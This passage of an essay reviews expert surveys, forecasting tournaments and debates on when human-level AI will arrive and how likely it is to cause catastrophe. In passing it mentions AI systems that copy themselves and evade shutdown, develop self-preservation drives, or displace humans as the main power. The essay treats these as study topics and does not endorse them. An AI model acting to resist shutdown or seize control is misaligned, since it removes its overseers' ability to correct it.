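In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years", while warning publicly about the danger. He and Dafoe pointed out that Müller and Bostrom did ask. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni replied that his main point was the need for data,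 and he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the main issue, because Etzioni asked about timing and drew a conclusion about danger. His third option also had no upper limit, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500 would have given the same answer. The poll is more useful for showing that none of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by 2026, which was correct, and that three-quarters expected it eventually.

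### What machine-learning researchers expect

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, runs the longest-running series of large surveys. Grace avoids choosing the experts herself by writing to everyone who recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the next two.

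| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
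| Median chance of an extremely bad one | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The date people usually quote, 2047, is for what Grace's team calls high-level machine intelligence. Their definition is stricter than the usual one because machines must beat people at *every* task. The date refers to when this would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it, and assumes that science continues without major disruption.

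The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to explain, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. One possibility is that the people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and tried to think of one that machines would take over last.

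A smaller change in wording also mattered. Some respondents named the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers averaged out at 17 years away. Others gave the chance of it happening within fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied 34 years. A journalist could therefore take 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey and describe each as the date experts expect. (For very small probabilities, asking for odds instead of percentages can change the answers far more.)

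None of these dates is for superintelligence. The closest question was how likely AI "vastly better than humans" at all professions would be after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, so the typical respondent doubts Bostrom's very fast transition but thinks a slower one more likely than not. Someone who held the typical view on both questions would see a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047, and so at least a 30% chance of vastly better AI by 2077 (60% of 50%).

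For the question about danger, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Its median was 5%, and its mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Three further questions, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, produced medians of 5% or 10%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey by a different team, in which machine-learning researchers answered similar questions in 2019. They gave even odds of human-level machines by 2060, but their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

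About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can evidently find the public debate ill-informed and still think there is a real chance of catastrophe.

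The 85% of researchers who ignored the invitation may be less concerned than those who responded. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that her team paid participants, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no cause to promote, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

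This makes it unlikely that a committed minority produced the result, but it also means much of the 5% comes from people who had hardly considered the subject. They know how to build AI systems, which is relevant, though few had studied how such systems might cause a catastrophe. Grace also acknowledges that she can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for other terrible outcomes.

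The 2023 answers predate almost everything the strongest current models can do. Grace ran another round in 2024. In October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon", and in May 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed no post about them.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys the same group of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, known as LEAP. The panel includes more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people from industry, and about 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a tested record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The Institute also surveys the public.

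In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It used its strict definition of AGI, with the 90th-percentile professional as the standard. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

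The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the typical expert thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't. Somebody who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance by about 2057. That person would still think AGI will probably arrive within the lifetime of people now in their thirties.

The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity as the technology of a century, 24% that it will rank with agriculture as the technology of a millennium, and 11% that it will be as momentous as the rise of humans. Only this last level sounds like superintelligence. Both groups had raised their expectations since summer 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

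The Institute often asks LEAP panellists to forecast what the panel itself will later say. It can then score the forecasts by counting votes, even if people still disagree about how far AI has come. But the answers are easy to misinterpret, and the Institute misinterpreted some of them. For its 2025 report, it described slow, moderate and rapid courses for AI up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP* then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid course, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures on its own. The 23% was actually a forecast of the share of panellists who would choose that course.

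A share of votes is not a probability, as Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how this affects LEAP's question. Suppose, in a variation on titotal's example, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share of votes she should predict is

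$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

Reporting her answer as a probability would overstate her belief by more than half.

By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction could not fix answers from people who had misread the question. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did. The Institute's researchers replied, fairly, that this was one of 18 questions and that their main findings did not depend on it.

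Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots would make coffee. Someone who expected no progress had no better option. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, answered that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

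The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities because panellists directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree. Majority agreement is still slightly different from the arrival of AGI, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2045, and expects colleagues to argue for five years about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050.

### People closest to the subject

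People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, polled attendees ahead of the event, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They gave even odds of AGI by 2033, defining it as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones.

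Selection explains at least part of this. People who think the risk is negligible rarely become leaders in AI safety, and the organisers invited only some of those leaders. One critic from within the field guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of its thinking. The question also didn't mention AI, so the 25% includes other causes, and one respondent had nuclear war in mind. Even in this group, individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave far lower probabilities of extinction from AI.

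Employees of AI companies also know the technology unusually well and have unusual reasons to believe in it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers expected that for their own jobs.

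The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mainly about the future. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But of those who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said that a task took a quarter of the time or less. The staff may have seen more of what is coming. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and its employees usually gain if the company succeeds. The survey can't separate these explanations.

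A Nobel-level discovery would not amount to superintelligence either, because people already make such discoveries. The more surprising figure may be the 39% of American adults, with no professional stake in the matter, who expect AI to match the best scientists in at least one field within about four years.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The surveys show that some serious AI researchers worry about extinction and some expect human-level machines soon, though critics have often claimed that none do. The low response rates hardly matter here, because a reasonable number of such researchers is enough to refute the critics' claim. In 2023, 58% of respondents, nearly 1,600 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 8% of the researchers invited would still have put it at 5% or more, all of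 them with recent publications at leading venues. The median is less secure, since it would be zero in that case. The concern also extends well outside AI safety. In another team's 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

It is much harder to show that any of the estimates is accurate. The blog Slate Star Codex noted that several of the experts behind the 2016 median were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. At most one of these groups can be close to the truth. Averaging many poor guesses can produce a good estimate, but only if the errors roughly cancel out, and here they may not, because most of the respondents read the same research and saw the same products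 appear. Their forecast date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months around the launch of ChatGPT.

Some of the shorter-range forecasts have already proved too cautious. In an earlier LEAP round, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Forecasts about mathematics were further off. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which put the solution in the 2040s at the earliest. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann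 hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

These errors came in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work and AI has improved fastest. They are a reason to distrust late dates for similar tasks, but weaker evidence that 2047 is too late a forecast for when machines will be able to do *every* task, since that date depends on the task they learn last.

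## Why informed people disagree, and what their forecasting records show

Surveys show how much experts disagree but seldom why, because respondents answer alone and nobody challenges them. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. They published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

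The study had 22 participants, 11 sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The other two sceptics and all the concerned participants were domain experts, meaning people with professional knowledge of the subject. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and by video call, and revised their forecasts. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants 31.

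The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this narrowly as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the human population stayed below one million or the economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI that permanently took power from a large and prosperous human population would not count. One reader who otherwise shared the concerned group's views commented that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome, so the definition probably lowered some people's estimates.

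The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned estimate was therefore 250 times the sceptical one at the start and about 170 times at the end. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

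Participants worked hard and each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the result well. This stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had tried the method. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run studies together, which nobody can do for a catastrophe in 2100.

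The researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The project can still show which beliefs keep two such groups from agreeing.

### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The researchers looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such ability. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair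 from the two groups by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Some arithmetic explains why the figure is so low. Let *D* be the disaster and *C* the crux coming true. A consistent person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences they would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

$$P(D) = P(C)\,P(D \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(D \mid \text{not } C)$$

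The researchers give two matching examples. In the first, a concerned participant whose credence is 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the credence to 6.2%, and the opposite answer would raise it to 29.7%. In the second, a sceptic whose credence is 1% finds a question with a 20% chance of an alarming answer, which would raise the credence to 3.37%, while the other answer would lower it to 0.41%. The sceptic's estimate could more than triple and still move by less than two and a half percentage points, so even a large change in a sceptic's view barely affects the gap when it is measured in percentage points.

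The equation also implies that if two people give a crux the same chance of coming true, neither can expect it to bring them closer, because each expects their own credence to stay the same on average. A useful crux therefore has to be something they already disagree about. Most of this dispute concerns what will happen after 2030.

The groups also cared about different questions. Research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, mattered most to the concerned group. The sceptics would respond more to new lethal technologies or to AI systems that caused harm while seeking power. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects would not have changed either group's estimates much. Even an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could leave a sceptic's estimate of extinction risk almost unchanged.

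One crux that did matter to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. Relying on peers this way could also keep both groups from changing their views, if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

### What the two groups agreed about

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics' median credence that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. Some sceptics added that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage.

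The groups also gave similar estimates when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including human extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The concerned group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly.

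Spreading the risk out explains only part of the sceptics' low number for this century. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 30% over a thousand years, it would come to about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times their 0.12%. They must also have thought that the very worst outcomes were a small part of the total, or that the danger would come late. There is evidence for the second explanation. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. (The question was ambiguous. It could cover a world in which people willingly follow AI advisers who serve them well.)

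The researchers identified four expectations behind the difference:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human being would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, and began from the fate of the large mammals on most continents, which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither comparison closely matches superintelligence. The mammals did not design humans and could not inspect them or switch them off, and the record of slow change comes entirely from a world in which nothing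 was more capable than people.

Many sceptics still found their own probability estimates worryingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

### Unfamiliar ideas, or different ones?

Another possible explanation is that the less worried experts don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, and found that their views fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

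The first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

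The same figures also fit the opposite explanation, that people who already worry about AI choose to work on safety and learn its vocabulary there. Field's sample makes this a serious possibility. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a safety fellowship that also funded the survey. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting that statement was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, so a handful of safety researchers could have produced much of it.

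Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the passages. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we would expect the warnings to have had some visible effect, though a few minutes' reading can't replace years of familiarity. Ignorance also wasn't limited to the less concerned, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning.

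The clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. Before the reading, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied everything that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI's risks between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and searched for the premises on which the two first diverged.

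Causal claims made up 40% of these root disagreements and forecasts 26%. Current facts made up 19%, although they were 39% of all premises in the arguments. Values accounted for 11%. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many good AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one. Yampolskiy expects that systems will keep modifying themselves and that the first catastrophic failure will leave no second chance.

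Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and they often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues used the language models to infer unstated premises, but such inferences are less reliable than quotations. Even so, they reached much the same conclusion as the adversarial collaboration by a very different method. They argue that research can narrow causal disagreements and that time will show which forecasts were right. This is of limited practical help, because the forecasts that matter most here concern the decades after 2030.

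### Whose forecasts have been better?

If debate cannot settle the matter, past accuracy might show whom to trust. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy and for persuading one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, scored forecasts on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute's companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to the advances AI later made.

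| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
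| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should multiply the odds in the experts' favour by the ratio in the last column for each result. But the four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so the combined ratio should be closer to that of a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1, than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

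On the climate questions, however, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

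Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well when most questions concern quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that don't happen, which is roughly the case in most years. They are useless for predicting when an unlikely event will happen.

The Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to believe, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-run risks. Thirty-eight questions, many of them unrelated to AI, are a weak test, so this result doesn't mean that both sides are equally right about extinction. More questions fall due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave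 it 9%.

Later forecasts of AI's abilities show a similar pattern. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Only one had been solved at the time. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

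Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as specialists in the subject. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

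A 60% forecast is not wrong when the event happens. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The median expert scored 0.16, the most doubtful quarter 0.49 or worse, and the most confident quarter better than 0.04. The date was more surprising than the event. If the median expert had spread that 60% evenly over the years to 2040, the first year would have received about 4%.

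People who worry about AI have done well on some short-range questions. Epoch AI scored 421 forecasters who had answered a survey about 2025. Half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual score of 82%) and slightly too high for a programming test (88%, against 81%).

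The forecasters were less accurate on questions other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion, and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Evidently, a person's success at predicting next year's test scores doesn't show whether their date for human-level AI is right.

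Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd judged superforecasters the most pessimistic about AI's abilities and AI experts closer to the truth. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in this conclusion, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but also admits that those forecasts underestimated the pace of progress.

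The leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 this small, anonymous website had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less reliable than most. Its verdict is also compatible with Todd's, because the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss.

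People who expected faster AI progress have the better recent forecasting record, though they often predicted advances too early. Nobody has a record of forecasting whether powerful AI would cause a catastrophe.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a non-specialist can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and the opinions of people qualified to assess them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

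Interests are often the easiest to check, and they can be checked just as well for an event that has never happened. Goldman cites a review of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The AI industry has similar interests. Jensen Huang, who dismisses Hinton's estimate of the risk, runs a company that sells AI chips. AI companies also gain when investors believe progress will be fast, so their leaders have a reason to exaggerate the technology's power as well as its safety.

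The concerned side has interests too. Safety researchers' salaries and grants depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the adversarial collaboration and helped to pay for LEAP. Its staff also helped to find the concerned participants for the collaboration. One safeguard is that Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, is a co-author of the LEAP report. Another is that the Forecasting Research Institute, which relies heavily on superforecasters, published the finding that they had done worst on AI and no better than simple rules. That finding deserves extra trust because it embarrasses the institute.

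Counting experts is less useful than it looks, because one expert may simply be repeating another. Suppose that expert *X* believes a hypothesis *H*, and then *Y* turns out to believe it too. Goldman shows that *Y*'s agreement should multiply the odds of *H* by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is true})}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is false})}$$

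If *Y* follows *X* regardless of the truth, the top and bottom of the ratio are equal, so the ratio is 1 and *Y*'s opinion adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that his principle about non-independent experts is not true in general. Even so, it would be rash to treat the eleven people on either side of the collaboration as independent sources of evidence. The concerned participants came through the contacts of one foundation and the effective altruism movement around it, and nine of the eleven sceptics had earned their reputations in the same kind of forecasting contest.

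Arguments and credentials help less. Goldman suggests that a listener who can't follow the technical details can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, but in the collaboration both sides had answers. As for credentials, Turing Award winners disagree with one another, and nobody has a qualification in predicting human extinction. The question requires both a machine-learning researcher's knowledge of how the systems work and a superforecaster's skill at judging probabilities.

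Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something others don't.

Extinction forecasts can't pass this test. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if it doesn't, survival is only weak evidence for the lower forecast. The concerned group's final estimate implied an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe, and the sceptics' implied 99.88%. Reaching 2100 without one would therefore favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1 (0.9988/0.80).

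Observers have to rely on the experts' records on related questions, some of which are more relevant than others. Correctly predicting an Olympiad medal is relevant to how soon AI will far surpass people, which is one of the four expectations that divided the groups. It is hardly relevant to the other three, which concern AI's goals, the difficulty of killing everybody and society's response. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether testers have found an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Accurate forecasts on that question would be better evidence than many correct predictions about mathematics.

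## When calling an idea silly counts as evidence against it

Many people dismiss superintelligence as silly without comparing forecasters' records. Dismissing ideas that sound silly saves time and is often right, but "silly" can mean at least five things, each needing different evidence.

| What "silly" may mean | What would support the charge | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Very improbable | A physical law that forbids it, or a poor record for similar forecasts | A way it could happen within known laws, and progress towards it |
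| Untestable | Believers who can name no observation that would change their minds | Experiments on parts of the claim |
| Borrowed from fiction | Arguments that need details found only in stories | An argument that works without the story |
| Held by odd people | Signs that belief spreads through loyalty or social pressure | Believers who reached the view separately, or against their own interests |
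| A distraction from real harms | Money, laws or attention moving away from those harms | Attention to both growing together |

Only the first of these directly contradicts the claim that somebody will build superintelligence. The claim could be untestable, have odd supporters, sound like a film plot, or distract people from something more urgent, and still be true.

### The case for trusting the reaction

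The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting ideas because they are so unlike anything familiar. Many people who fear superintelligence write on the website LessWrong, yet its entry *Absurdity heuristic* calls the habit "normally very useful" for detecting nonsense. For example, people can use it to reject designs for perpetual-motion machines, since nobody has time to examine every one.

Most radical forecasts fail, and failed forecasts about AI have been unusually public. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This history is a good reason to distrust dates but a weaker reason to think the predicted machines will never arrive, because some of the predictions came true late. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove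 an important new theorem. A computer beat the champion in 1997, but arguably none proved an important new theorem until the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

Clever arguments can also lead people astray. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski made this case to web developers in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He asks listeners to imagine that visitors in funny robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems irrefutable. Judging the arguments on their merits is the "inside view". Cegłowski would trust the "outside view", which means ignoring the arguments and looking at the situation, in which the visitors live in a remote compound, speak in unison and look like a cult.

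Cegłowski knows from experience that he is easily persuaded. When driving home through Vermont at night, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and believed each in turn, until he noticed that they contradicted one another. People who have believed several incompatible theories have learned that feeling convinced is poor evidence. Cegłowski thinks the danger is greater with superintelligence because its defenders are very clever and rely on long chains of abstract reasoning.

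This is sound advice, but the outside view depends on which comparison is chosen. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, compare people who warn about AI with the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours that the rubber seals on the rockets might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, managers overruled them, and seven people died. The official's disdain was not evidence about the seals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind today's AI, resemble Boisjoly more than they resemble visitors in robes. Price and Connelly acknowledge that the resemblance is imperfect, because Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about and its launch was imminent, while AGI's was not.

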